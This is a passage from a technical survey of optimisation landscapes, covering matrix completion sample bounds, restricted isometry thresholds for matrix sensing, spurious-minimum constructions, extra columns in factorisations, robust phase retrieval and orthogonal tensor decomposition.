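A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not apply to any sample of this matrix, even a complete one. For the same r, κ and μ, the formula gives a probability below 1 only when d exceeds about 2.3 million, and it gives 1 percent when d is about 310 million.

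The natural comparison is with a convex method that does not factorise the matrix. Among all matrices that agree with the known entries, it finds the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that this recovers most matrices of moderate rank from about d^1.2 · r log d entries. Later work by several groups reduced this to about μrd log² d under the standard incoherence condition, which is 0.002 of all entries in the example.

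Hariri (2026), in *Optimal Matrix Completion*, settled how the number of required entries grows. The convex method needs only on the order of μrd log d entries, and no method can succeed with fewer than a constant fraction of this, provided that μr log d is small compared with d. Hariri developed the proofs with help from AI models and checked both bounds in the proof assistant Lean.

No method can do better, as shown by a matrix with r square rank-one blocks along the diagonal, each with d/(μr) rows and entries ±1, and zeros elsewhere. Its incoherence is μ. Only d/(μr) positions in a row of a block carry information about that row's sign. The sample misses all of them with probability about exp(−pd/(μr)), and then any method can only guess the sign. Avoiding this in every such row requires p to be about (μr log d)/d.

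Among landscape theorems for the factorised loss that match this setting, a 2019 result by Ji Chen and Xiaodong Li requires the smallest sample. As *Nonconvex Matrix Completion with Linearly Parameterized Factors* (2020) restates it, there are no spurious local minima if p is at least of order max{μr log d, μ²r²κ²}/d, which gives 0.0004 in the example.

Other researchers have proved guarantees for particular algorithms without analysing the whole landscape. *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (Cai, Lu and You, 2026) studies a version of gradient descent that moves along the surface formed by matrices of rank r and returns to it after each step. The method recovers M from about μrd log d · log(dκ) entries, a number that grows linearly with r.

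Cai and colleagues need a carefully built starting point for this. A common choice is to fill the unknown positions with zeros, divide by p and keep the r largest singular values. They prove that for some incoherent matrices this choice needs a sample size that grows with κ², because the sampling error of the large singular values hides the small ones. Their method starts from the zero matrix and repeatedly adds the error on the known entries, rescaled by the sampling rate. After each addition it keeps only the singular values above a threshold, which falls by a factor of 4 each time, so it recovers the large parts of M before the small ones.

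The table gives the fraction of entries that each theorem requires, ignoring constants, for d = 10⁶, r = 10, κ = 2 and μ = 1.

| Result | What it covers | Fraction p required | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge, Lee and Ma | Landscape | max{μ⁶κ⁸r⁴, μ⁴κ²r⁶} log² d/d | 760 |
| Ge, Jin and Zheng | Landscape | μ³r⁴κ⁴ log d/d | 2.2 |
| Chen and Li | Landscape | max{μr log d, μ²r²κ²}/d | 0.0004 |
| Cai and colleagues | One algorithm with a special start | μr log d · log(dκ)/d | 0.002 |
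| Earlier convex bound | Convex method | μr log² d/d | 0.002 |
| Hariri | Convex method | μr log d/d | 0.00014 |

The comparison depends on the rank because Chen and Li's bound grows with the rank squared. Their bound is about three times Hariri's in the example, but for r = 100 it would be 0.04 and Hariri's would be 0.0014. The example also uses the most favourable value of μ, which is 1. At this size, a random ten-dimensional subspace has a μ of nearly 5 under the eigenvector definition, which would raise Ge, Jin and Zheng's requirement about a hundredfold.

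The constants matter even more, because Hariri's theorem holds with the constant 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. Even for r = 1 and μ = 1, this makes the required p exceed 1 unless d is larger than about 8 trillion. The table is therefore useful for comparing how the requirements grow, but not for predicting how many ratings a real system needs.

The convex method needs a smaller sample, but its memory use can make it less practical. According to Ge, Lee and Ma, the fastest algorithms with a proven guarantee for it must store about d² numbers, which is a trillion in the example. Minimising the factorised loss requires storing only dr numbers, or ten million, and its gradient involves only the known entries.

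### Gradient descent without the regulariser

Practitioners usually leave out the regulariser, and gradient descent still works. The landscape theorems do not explain this, because they need the regulariser to rule out points with large rows. An explanation has to follow the path of gradient descent and show that the rows of the iterates stay small without the regulariser.

In 2018, Cong Ma (not the Ma cited above) and co-authors did this for gradient descent with a suitable starting point. They showed that near the solution the loss function curves upwards in the directions that matter, as long as the rows stay short, and that the iterates never leave the region where this holds. Cai and colleagues give the sample size as μ³r³d log³ d when κ is bounded. In the example, this corresponds to p of about 2.6, which is again impossible because p is a probability.

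Such proofs often use a leave-one-out argument. For each row i, they compare the real run of the algorithm with a second run in which the complete data replace the sampled data in row i and column i. The second run doesn't depend on which entries of row i were sampled, and it stays close to the real run because their data differ only in one row and one column. The real iterate is therefore almost independent of the sample in row i, so row i of the iterate is very unlikely to grow by chance.

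Starting close to the origin removes the need for a special starting point. There the cubic part of the gradient is negligible, and one step of gradient descent with step size η is approximately

x → x + 2ηM_Ωx,

where M_Ω is M with its unknown entries set to zero. Repeating this step amplifies the component of x along the top eigenvector of M_Ω more than any other component. With enough entries, M_Ω is close to pM, so this eigenvector is close to z.

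*Rank-1 Matrix Completion with Gradient Descent and Small Random Initialization* (2022) proves this for rank one. From a small random start, gradient descent enters the region around z or −z, with bounds on every coordinate, and then converges geometrically. It takes longer from a smaller start, but more data permit a larger one. Ignoring logarithms, the length of the starting vector can be of order d^(−1/4) when the number of known entries is close to the minimum, and of order d^(−1/8) when it is about d^1.5. For d = 10⁶ these are about 0.03 and 0.18.

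The theorem requires about μ⁵d log²² d entries. This is optimal up to logarithmic factors, since every method needs on the order of d log d, but those factors are enormous. For μ = 1 and a constant of 1, the required number is smaller than the d² entries of the full matrix only when d exceeds about 10⁴⁴. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows with d but does not cover any matrix that could exist on a computer.

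*Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion* (2024) covers general rank, including the case where U has more columns than the rank of M because the rank was overestimated. Many proofs for related problems rely on measurements that nearly preserve the norm of every low-rank matrix. Those proofs do not carry over because a sample of entries does not nearly preserve the norm of e₁e₁ᵀ, for example.

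Cui and Xu use their alignment argument to derive local results for unregularised gradient descent, including with noisy data. In problems such as matrix completion, where the loss behaves well only for matrices with short rows, their starting point must be close to the solution in every row as well as overall. They then show that each step also shrinks the largest row error, so the iterates stay where the loss behaves well.

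## When the matrix results hold and when they fail

In matrix completion, each observation is a single entry of M. Matrix sensing is a more general problem in which each observation is a weighted sum of entries, ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩, with a known matrix of weights Aᵢ. The loss is

f(U) = ½‖A(UUᵀ − M)‖²,

where A(E) is the list of the m numbers ⟨A₁, E⟩, …, ⟨A_m, E⟩. PCA is the special case in which A lists every entry. The weights can be anything, so matrix sensing is a good place to find out how far the data may depart from the full matrix before spurious minima appear.

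### How much the measurements may distort

The restricted isometry constant δ says how far the measurements may change the size of a low-rank matrix. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ ‖A(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖E‖²

holds for every matrix E of rank at most 2r. The rank is 2r because the error UUᵀ − M is a difference of two matrices of rank r. If the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, suitably scaled, then on the order of rd/δ² measurements achieve a given δ with high probability. Matrix completion falls outside this theory, because a sample of entries can miss a matrix such as e₁e₁ᵀ altogether.

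Ge, Jin and Zheng carry the aligned proof over to matrix sensing in one line. At a stationary point, the curvature identity gives

curvature along Δ = ‖A(ΔΔᵀ)‖² − 3‖A(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ −(1 − 5δ)‖E‖²,

where the last step uses ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≤ 2‖E‖². If δ is below 1/5, the curvature is negative whenever E is not zero, so there are no spurious minima.

The value 1/5 belongs to the proof and not to the problem. When M has rank one and U has one column, the true threshold is 1/2, as Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019) proved in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*. Their counterexample at 1/2 belongs to a simple family with one member for each δ. Let M = zzᵀ with z = (1, 0). For a symmetric error E with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, choose measurements with

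‖A(E)‖² = a² + c² + 2δac + 2(1 + δ)b².

The true squared norm is a² + c² + 2b², and 2ac lies between −(a² + c²) and a² + c², so the restricted isometry constant is δ. Now consider the point x = (0, √δ), which is perpendicular to z. The gradient there is zero, and the loss is ½(1 − δ²). The curvature is 4δ along the second coordinate and

2(1 + δ)(2δ − 1)

along the first, which is the direction of z. For δ below 1/2 this is negative and x is a saddle. For δ above 1/2 both curvatures are positive and x is a spurious local minimum. At δ = 0.6, for example, its loss is 0.32, compared with 0.5 at the origin and 0 at the solution.

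At exactly 1/2 the curvature toward z is zero. The point then meets both optimality conditions but is not a local minimum, because the loss falls in proportion to x₁⁴ along the curve x₂² = ½ − 2x₁². Zhang and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent fails on this example 12 percent of the time.

The example also shows where the aligned proof fails. At δ = 1/2 the true values are ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² = 2.25 and ‖E‖² = 1.25, which would give a curvature along Δ of 2.25 − 3.75 = −1.5. The measurements raise the first term to 3.25 and lower ‖E‖² to 0.75, so the curvature becomes 3.25 − 2.25 = 1. In this family the aligned direction stops having negative curvature at about δ = 0.39, but x remains a saddle until 0.5, so between those values there is still a descent direction that does not point at the solution.

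To find the sharp threshold, Zhang and colleagues fixed x and z and looked for the smallest δ at which some set of measurements makes x a second-order stationary point, rather than searching for a direction of improvement. Even checking the constant of a given set of measurements is NP-hard, but this question can be written as a convex problem because the gradient and the Hessian are linear in the matrix AᵀA and only the subspace spanned by x and z matters. When x and z have one column, they derived a lower bound on this δ. If x is perpendicular to z, its squared length is ρ² times that of z, and ρ is not too large, then δ must be at least 1 − 2ρ² + 2ρ⁴. This bound is smallest at ρ² = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, and no other position of x gives a smaller value.

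When δ exceeds 1/2, almost every pair x and z admits measurements that make x a spurious minimum, but the region near the solution stays free of spurious minima for much larger δ. With δ up to 0.86, for instance, no spurious minimum has relative error ‖xxᵀ − M‖/‖M‖ below one half. Methods that never increase the loss can therefore still reach the solution from a good enough starting point.

The threshold is 1/2 for every rank if U has exactly as many columns as the rank of M. Zhang and colleagues could only search numerically for higher ranks, and their search wrongly suggested that the threshold rises with the rank. A 2021 proof of the 1/2 threshold covers symmetric matrices without noise. In *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, Andrew McRae and Richard Zhang extend it to rectangular matrices without a balancing term, and give counterexamples at the threshold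 for every rank. Convex methods tolerate more distortion, up to δ = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

### Which entries are known

The completion theorems assume that the observed entries are chosen at random. To see what can happen otherwise, consider the 3×3 matrix M = zzᵀ with z = (1, ε, 1), where 0 < ε < 1, and suppose we know every entry except the one in the top right corner and its mirror image. These entries determine M completely. The first diagonal entry gives z₁ = 1 up to an overall sign, and the entry to its right, z₁z₂ = ε, then gives z₂ = ε. The last entry of the second row, z₂z₃ = ε, gives z₃ = 1, so the missing entry z₁z₃ is 1.

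Yet x = (1, 0, −1) is a local minimum, at which the predicted entry is −1. The gradient at x is zero and the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues for every ε below 1. The loss there is 2ε² + ½ε⁴, or about 0.02 for ε = 0.1. To get from x to z, the third coordinate would have to pass through 0, where it fits the last diagonal entry badly. Only the two entries of size ε indicate that its sign is wrong, and their effect on the loss is too small to offset that misfit.

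Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this mechanism in *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* to build problems with exponentially many spurious minima. In one example, z alternates between 1 and 0, and the observed entries are the diagonal of M and the entries next to it.

1. Every known entry off the diagonal is 0, because each 1 in z has only zeros as neighbours. The data therefore do not tie the signs of the ones together. Any choice of signs fits perfectly, which gives 2^(d/2) global minima when d is even.
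2. The loss curves strictly upwards in all directions at each of these minima.
3. Now change z slightly so that its zeros become small nonzero numbers. The entries next to the diagonal then link all the signs, and only z and −z fit. But because of the strict curvature, each old minimum only moves a little and remains a local minimum.

For d = 20, 1,022 of the 1,024 such minima are spurious. Yalcin and colleagues prove that in the rank-one construction, most gradient methods with a random start end at a spurious minimum with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows.

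For rank r, Yalcin and colleagues replace the single entries with r×r blocks, and a graph with one node per group of r rows specifies which blocks are known. If the graph is connected and contains a cycle of odd length (a loop from a node to itself counts), and if every block of M is invertible, the known blocks determine M, and a simple algorithm finds it in polynomial time by following the edges. The factorised loss can still have on the order of 2^(d−2r) distinct spurious minima, so the difficulty comes from the loss function and not from a lack of information. They also give a problem that has no spurious minima at first but acquires exponentially many when more entries become known.

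Incoherence does not rule these examples out, since the large entries of z are spread over half the coordinates. The regulariser on large rows does not help either, because the spurious minima have no large rows. The proof fails where it compares sampled sums with full sums. In the 3×3 example with ε = 0.1, the squared error ‖E‖² is about 8.04, of which only 0.04 is in the known positions and the rest is in the missing entry. For a large enough random sample, the concentration theorem ensures that no incoherent error is concentrated in the missing entries in this way.

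### Extra columns that remove spurious minima

Practitioners often give U more columns than the rank of M, partly because they don't know the rank and partly because they expect the extra columns to make optimisation easier. A short argument supports this expectation for any loss φ(UUᵀ) where φ is a convex function of the matrix, as in PCA, sensing and completion.

Let K be the gradient of φ with respect to the matrix, taken at UUᵀ. In PCA, K is UUᵀ − M. The point U is stationary when KU = 0. Suppose the columns of U are linearly dependent. A factor rotation then makes one of them zero, and moving that column along a vector v gives the curvature 2vᵀKv. If U is a local minimum, K therefore has no negative eigenvalues. Since φ is convex and KU = 0, every symmetric X without negative eigenvalues satisfies

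φ(X) ≥ φ(UUᵀ) + ⟨K, X − UUᵀ⟩ = φ(UUᵀ) + ⟨K, X⟩ ≥ φ(UUᵀ),

so U is a global minimum.

A spurious minimum must therefore have r linearly independent columns, all of which K sends to zero. For a symmetric matrix this amounts to r(r + 1)/2 conditions. In matrix sensing, K is a combination of the m weight matrices, so only m numbers are available to meet them. If

r(r + 1)/2 > m,

which means r above roughly √(2m), spurious minima can survive only by coincidence, and adding a small random linear term to the loss removes the coincidences for almost every choice of that term. This is the Burer–Monteiro counting rule, named after the two researchers who popularised the factorisation of large matrix problems in the early 2000s. It needs no assumption about the quality of the measurements. The random term is not just a convenience, however, since without it spurious points can persist above the threshold.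 The rule is also close to the best possible for data without special structure.

For structured data, the counting rule requires far too many columns. In synchronisation, for example, the task is to recover n orthogonal s×s matrices, such as the orientations of n cameras, from noisy products of pairs. The factorised method replaces each unknown with an s×r matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors. For a thousand 3×3 matrices, this imposes six conditions per matrix, or 6,000 in all, so the counting rule requires 110 columns, although gradient descent works well with a handful.

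*Improved Global Landscape Guarantees for Low-rank Factorization in Synchronization* (Ling, 2026) explains part of this. Its theorem uses a matrix L, built from the data and the best solution, that is zero on the solution and positive in every other direction. With complete data and no noise, all the positive eigenvalues of L are equal, and noise spreads them out. The landscape is benign if the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue is below a threshold that depends only on r and s. For s = 1, where the unknowns are signs, the threshold is exactly r, a sharp result that others had already proved. For s = 3, it is 1.01 with four columns, 1.47 with six and 2.41 with ten.

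An example with five unknown signs arranged in a ring shows what the additional column does. Suppose the data indicate only that each sign agrees with its two neighbours. With two columns, each sign becomes a point on a circle, and the fit improves as neighbouring points move closer together. If the points are spaced 72 degrees apart, so that the ring winds once around the circle, no small movement improves the fit, even though the best arrangement puts all five points in one place. The eigenvalue ratio is about 2.62, which is above the threshold of 2 for two columns and below the threshold of 3 for three. With three columns, the points lie on a sphere, and the ring can move off the equator toward a pole and shrink to a single point.

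Ling also constructs spurious stationary points that meet the second-order conditions at a ratio of 2r/(s + 1). For s = 3 and r = 10 this ratio is 5, so the true threshold lies between 2.41 and 5. Ling conjectures that the upper value is correct.

Distance problems have seen a similar improvement. The task is to recover n points in ℓ dimensions from their pairwise distances, as in working out the shape of a molecule. The squared-stress loss is

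½ Σ (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²,

summed over the pairs whose distance dᵢⱼ we know. The number of columns is the dimension in which we let the points move. If they may move only in the original ℓ dimensions, there can be spurious minima even when all distances are known, with as few as ℓ + 2 points. Criscitiello (2026) proves in *Doubling the dimension yields a benign landscape for the squared-stress* that with all distances known, 2(ℓ + 1) dimensions are always enough. For points in ordinary space this is 8, however many points there are. For a thousand points, the counting rule would ask for about a thousand columns, and the best earlier guarantee for arbitrary points grows like √(nℓ), which is about 55.

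The aligned proof cannot give this result, because the squared-stress measurements distort low-rank matrices badly. The centred matrix of inner products between the points plays the role of M, and the measurements multiply the squared norm of some centred matrices by 1 and of others by n. Criscitiello instead works with the inverse of the measurement map, which equals the identity minus a simple correction that depends only on a matrix's diagonal entries. The conditions for a second-order stationary point then require one ellipsoid to lie inside another, and a direction of improvement corresponds to a plane that shows it does not.

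Numerical experiments had suggested that ℓ + 1 dimensions suffice, and Criscitiello proves this for up to ℓ + 3 points. For more points it remains a conjecture. The conjecture is for the case where all the distances are known, and it is false if even one is missing.

### Extra columns that create spurious minima

McRae and Zhang found that additional columns can also make a landscape worse. Let k be the rank of M and r ≥ k the number of columns. Their theorem says that there are no spurious minima in noiseless matrix sensing if the restricted isometry constant for matrices of rank r + k satisfies

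δ < 1/(1 + √(k/r)).

The right side grows with r, so more columns help in this respect. For k = 1 it is 0.5 with one column, 0.67 with four and 0.91 with a hundred. But the error UUᵀ − M can have rank r + k, so every added column enlarges the set of matrices that the measurements must not distort, and the constant on the left can grow as well.

A version of their construction in five dimensions shows the constant overtaking the threshold. Let M = e₁e₁ᵀ and choose measurements with

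‖A(E)‖² = 1.8‖E‖² − 1.6⟨G, E⟩²,

where G is the diagonal matrix with entries 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1, divided by √8 so that its norm is 1. The measurements nearly overlook errors proportional to G, which has rank five. Matrices of low rank can't resemble G closely, so they fare better.

| Columns r | Rank r + 1 | Range of ‖A(E)‖²/‖E‖² | δ after rescaling | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
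| 2 | 3 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

There are no spurious minima when U has one or two columns, but with four, the matrix whose columns are √0.4 times e₂, e₃, e₄ and e₅ is a spurious local minimum. Its loss is 0.18, compared with 0.5 at U = 0 and 0 at the solution, and the loss has curvature 0.72 in the direction that turns any one of its columns toward e₁. Together, the four columns approximate the part of G that the measurements do not fully distinguish from M, which one column cannot do.

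Adding a fifth column removes the spurious minimum again. The new column starts at zero, and moving it along e₁ gives a curvature of −0.72. No other spurious minimum remains either, because U now has as many columns as rows. If its columns are dependent, the earlier argument applies. If they are independent, U is invertible, so KU = 0 implies K = 0.

McRae and Zhang prove that, however small the restricted isometry constant is for matrices of rank 2k, some set of measurements with that constant produces a spurious local minimum at some larger number of columns r. For k = 1 and a constant of 0.05, their formula gives an example with 20 columns.

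These counterexamples are hand-built, so McRae and Zhang also tried Gaussian measurements. They took 50×51 matrices of rank 2 with both nonzero singular values equal to 1, and 475 measurements, which is about 2.35 times 2 × (50 + 51). They ran a second-order optimisation method from random starting points, varying the number of columns in the factors, and averaged the error over 50 random draws of the measurements. The landscape looked benign with two columns, had spurious minima with slightly more, and looked benign again with many more. They do not explain this pattern, and it comes from a single problem size. With 475 measurements, the counting rule guarantees success only for 31 or more columns, and only with the added random term.

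The "matrix LASSO" of their title is the same problem with noisy measurements and a penalty (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) on the factors, which favours matrices with small singular values. Under the condition on δ, every second-order stationary point has an error of at most

[6√k λ + √(r + k) · max(ν − λ, 0)] / (1/(1 + √(k/r)) − δ),

where ν measures the strength of the noise. Without a penalty, the numerator grows with the number of columns, because unused columns fit noise. With k = 2, going from 2 columns to 48 multiplies it by 3.5. Once λ reaches ν, the second term vanishes and the numerator no longer depends on r. The penalty therefore removes the statistical cost of extra columns. It does not remove the spurious minima, since McRae and Zhang have counterexamples for every λ.

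When the restricted isometry constant for rank 2k lies between 0.5 and 0.71, convex methods succeed, but the factorised problem with k columns may have a spurious local minimum. Adding columns rules out such minima only if the constant grows slowly with the rank. For example, 6k columns are enough if the constant is still below 0.71 at rank 7k.

### Objectives with kinks

Like other landscape proofs, the proof for PCA with unequal noise levels transferred the benign landscape of the expected objective to the sampled one. This step requires the gradient and Hessian of the sampled objective to be close to their expected values. If the loss has kinks, as the absolute value does, they may not be close however much data we have.

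Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) prove this for robust phase retrieval in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*. The task is to recover a unit vector z in d dimensions, up to sign, from the squares (aᵢ·z)² for n random Gaussian vectors aᵢ. This is rank-one matrix sensing with weights aᵢaᵢᵀ, but the objective adds up absolute errors, which makes it less sensitive to a few grossly wrong measurements:

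F(x) = (1/n) Σ |(aᵢ·x)² − (aᵢ·z)²|.

The expected objective has no spurious local minima. Its only minima are z and −z, and it has a local maximum at the origin. The only other stationary points are the vectors of length about 0.44 perpendicular to z. These are strict saddles, with curvature of about −1.57 along z and 1.57 in the radial direction.

The sampled objective can have spurious minima near these saddles. For every fixed d ≥ 4, the probability of at least one stays above 0.136 as n tends to infinity, and the expected number grows at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1), which is n⁴ when d = 10.

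A one-variable example shows why. Suppose the expected objective is −t², with a maximum at 0, and sampling adds c|t|, where c is the average of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. Half the time c is positive, and then c|t| is larger than t² close to 0, so 0 becomes a local minimum surrounded by a barrier of height c²/4 at distance c/2. For n = 10,000, a typical c is 0.01 and the barrier is only 0.000025 high. More data lowers the barrier but does not make the local minimum less likely. If sampling had added a smooth term ct instead, the maximum would have moved to c/2.

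In robust phase retrieval, each measurement adds kinks to the objective along the planes where aᵢ·x equals aᵢ·z or −aᵢ·z. A sharp local minimum can form where d such planes meet. Wang and colleagues count these minima by multiplying three quantities.

- There are about n^d ways to choose d measurements, and each choice, with a fixed pattern of signs, gives one candidate point.
- A candidate lies within a distance of order 1/√n of the saddles with a probability of order 1/n.
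- It is a minimum only if the combined slope of all the other measurements is small enough for the d kinks to hold it in place. This slope typically has size √n in each of d directions and has to fall in a region of fixed size, which happens with a probability of order n^(−d/2).

The product is of order n^(d/2 − 1). Rare samples with very many minima could produce a large average, so Wang and colleagues also bound the average of the squared count, which yields the 0.136. They developed the proof with help from ChatGPT, which suggested restricting the count to a thin tube around the saddles.

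Their simulations suggest that the bound is conservative. With d = 4, more than half of the random problems had a spurious minimum at every sample size tested from 12 to 64 measurements. But these minima seem to interfere little with optimization. In a hundred dimensions, Wang and colleagues started a randomly perturbed subgradient method, the counterpart of gradient descent for functions with kinks, close to the saddles. The share of runs that recovered z rose sharply at around four measurements per dimension and was high beyond that. A benign landscape therefore cannot explain the method's success here, and nobody has yet found another explanation. Other researchers have shown that rounding off the kinks by a small fixed amount removes the spurious minima.

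## Tensor decomposition: optima that are isolated points

When a matrix factor U has two or more columns, the data determine UUᵀ but not U itself, because rotating U leaves UUᵀ unchanged. This ambiguity does not matter for predicting missing ratings, but it does when the goal is to recover the columns, each of which describes a separate source of the data. A tensor with three or more indices can determine each column, and the optima are then isolated points.

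### What the fourth moments add

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard example. Several sources emit signals at once, and each sensor records a different mixture of them. We write a recording as y = Ax, where the entries of x are the independent source signals and A is an unknown d×d matrix. The task is to find the columns a₁, …, a_d of A from recordings alone. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) mentions uses of ICA in signal processing, neuroscience and econometrics.

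Ge and colleagues work out the case in which each signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability and A is orthogonal. The covariance matrix of y is then AAᵀ, which is the identity for every orthogonal A, so PCA gives no information about the columns. The fourth moments do. For a unit vector u, the average of (u·y)⁴ is 3 − 2Σ(aᵢ·u)⁴, so we can estimate

T(u, u, u, u) = Σ(aᵢ·u)⁴ = ½(3 − average of (u·y)⁴)

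from the recordings. Here T is the sum of the tensors aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ. A standard Gaussian variable has fourth moment 3, so maximising T(u, u, u, u) means looking for the direction in which the data are least like a Gaussian. Along a component, u·y is always 1 or −1 and T(u, u, u, u) reaches its maximum, 1.

If A is not orthogonal, a linear transformation called whitening first makes the covariance the identity and A orthogonal. With other source distributions, each component has its own weight, so T = Σλᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ. A Gaussian source has weight zero. ICA still works with one Gaussian source but not with two, because two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

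### Rotating a pair of components

The difference between order two and order four already appears in the plane. Let the true components be e₁ and e₂, and rotate the pair by an angle θ:

u₁ = (cos θ, sin θ), u₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ).

The matrix loss ‖u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ − I‖² is zero for every θ. For the tensor loss, note that the inner product of a⊗a⊗a⊗a and b⊗b⊗b⊗b is (a·b)⁴. Expanding the square gives

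‖Σuᵢ⊗uᵢ⊗uᵢ⊗uᵢ − Σeᵢ⊗eᵢ⊗eᵢ⊗eᵢ‖² = 2 + 2 − 4(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) = 2 sin²(2θ).

The loss is zero only at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where the rotated pair is e₁ and e₂ again, up to order and sign. Between these angles it rises to 2, the same loss as approximating the tensor by zero. The circle of solutions has become four isolated solutions separated by barriers, and pairs with the opposite orientation give four more.

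If u₁, …, u_d are perpendicular unit vectors in d dimensions, the same calculation gives a tensor loss of 2(d − Σ(uᵢ·eⱼ)⁴), summed over all i and j. For each i, the squares (uᵢ·eⱼ)² add up to 1, so the fourth powers add up to at most 1, with equality only if uᵢ is one of the vectors ±eⱼ. For a matrix, the expansion has squares in place of fourth powers, and they add up to d for every choice of the uᵢ.

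More generally, *Orthogonal and unitary tensor decomposition from an algebraic perspective* (2015) proves that a weighted sum of powers of perpendicular unit vectors has only one such decomposition if the order is at least three, even when the weights are equal. For matrices, uniqueness requires distinct eigenvalues, since the d × d identity matrix is the sum of uᵢuᵢᵀ over any d perpendicular unit vectors.

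However, few symmetric tensors of order three or higher have an orthogonal decomposition. Every symmetric matrix has one, but *Orthogonal Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors* (2014) shows that the orthogonally decomposable tensors in d dimensions form a set of dimension d(d + 1)/2, whatever their order. For d = 10 that is 55, while a symmetric fourth-order tensor has 715 free entries. A tensor estimated from data will almost never lie exactly in this set.

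### Slope and curvature on a sphere

To find one component, we maximise f(x) = Σ(aᵢ·x)⁴ over unit vectors x. We fix the length of x because doubling x multiplies f by 16. If there are d components, we can again take them as the axes, so that f(x) = x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴.

On the sphere, x can move only in directions v perpendicular to x. Moving along the great circle x cos t + v sin t, with v of length 1, gives

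f(x cos t + v sin t) ≈ f(x) + 4t Σxᵢ³vᵢ + ½t²(12 Σxᵢ²vᵢ² − 4f(x)).

The coefficient of t is the slope along v. It is zero in every permitted direction exactly when the vector with entries xᵢ³ is a multiple of x. Taking the inner product with x shows that the multiplier is f(x), so the gradient on the sphere has entries 4(xᵢ³ − f(x)xᵢ).

The bracket after ½t² is the curvature along v. Its first term is the ordinary second derivative of f. The term −4f(x) arises because the path bends, which shortens x to x cos t and lowers f. For any function on the sphere, Ma likewise restricts the ordinary Hessian to the permitted directions and subtracts the inner product of x with the ordinary gradient.

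Because we are maximising, a strict saddle here is a saddle with a direction of positive curvature. Ge and colleagues proved a version of their escape theorem for such constrained problems, in which the algorithm returns to the sphere after each noisy gradient step.

### The proof for orthogonal tensors

The proof that only the components and their negatives are local maxima has the same outline as the eigenvector proof for PCA.

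**Step 1.** At a stationary point, xᵢ³ = f(x)xᵢ for every i, so each entry is either zero or has square f(x). If s entries are nonzero, their squares add up to 1, so f(x) = 1/s and each nonzero entry is 1/√s or −1/√s. Conversely, every vector of this form is stationary.

**Step 2.** Suppose s is at least 2, and let xᵢ and xⱼ be nonzero. Take the direction v that has the sign of xᵢ in position i, minus the sign of xⱼ in position j, and zeros elsewhere, divided by √2. It is perpendicular to x because xᵢ and xⱼ have equal size. Moving along v increases one of the two entries and shrinks the other, and the curvature is

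12 · (1/s) − 4/s = 8/s.

This is positive, so x is not a local maximum. (Ma's printed proof leaves out the signs, and its test direction is perpendicular to x only if the two entries have the same sign.)

**Step 3.** If s = 1, then x is ±eᵢ. Every permitted direction has a zero in position i, so the first term of the curvature is zero and the curvature is −4 in all directions. These points are therefore strict local maxima, with f = 1. They are also global maxima, because Σxᵢ⁴ is at most (Σxᵢ²)² = 1 for any unit vector.

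In the original coordinates, the local maxima are exactly ±a₁, …, ±a_d, and all of them are global.

Ma assumes for simplicity that there are d components, because placing weight in other directions only lowers f. With fewer than d, the strict saddle property fails, because a vector perpendicular to all the components has f = 0, zero gradient and zero curvature in every direction. The statement about local maxima still holds, since such a vector is a global minimum. Restricting x to the span of the components removes these points. Setting the last two indices of T equal and summing over them gives the matrix Σaᵢaᵢᵀ, from which the span is easy to compute. With more than d components, which cannot all be perpendicular to one another, no such list of stationary points is available, and *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions* (2017) uses probabilistic methods instead.

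### Three dimensions: a cube

For d = 3, each stationary point lies in the direction of a face centre, an edge midpoint or a corner of a cube centred at the origin with its faces perpendicular to the axes.

| Stationary points | Example | Number | f | Curvatures | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face centres | (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 | −4, −4 | maximum |
| Edge midpoints | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 12 | 1/2 | 4, −2 | saddle |
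| Corners | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 8 | 1/3 | 8/3, 8/3 | minimum |

At an edge midpoint, f rises across the edge toward the two neighbouring faces and falls along the edge toward the two corners.

Continuous gradient ascent moves x to the centre of the cube face above which it starts. Each entry changes at the rate 4xᵢ(xᵢ² − f(x)), so the logarithm of |xᵢ/xⱼ| changes at the rate 4(xᵢ² − xⱼ²), and the larger of two entries keeps growing relative to the smaller. All entries except the one that starts largest in absolute value therefore shrink to zero. Only points that start exactly above an edge or a corner fail to reach a maximum.

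In d dimensions, each nonzero pattern of the signs −, 0 and + gives one stationary point, for a total of 3ᵈ − 1. For d = 10 there are 59,048, of which 20 are maxima, 1,024 are minima and 58,004 are saddles. At each saddle or minimum, some direction has curvature of at least 8/d, which is 0.8 for d = 10. All stationary points other than the components have values of ½ or less, so an ascent method that reaches a value above ½ and never decreases it can converge only to a component.

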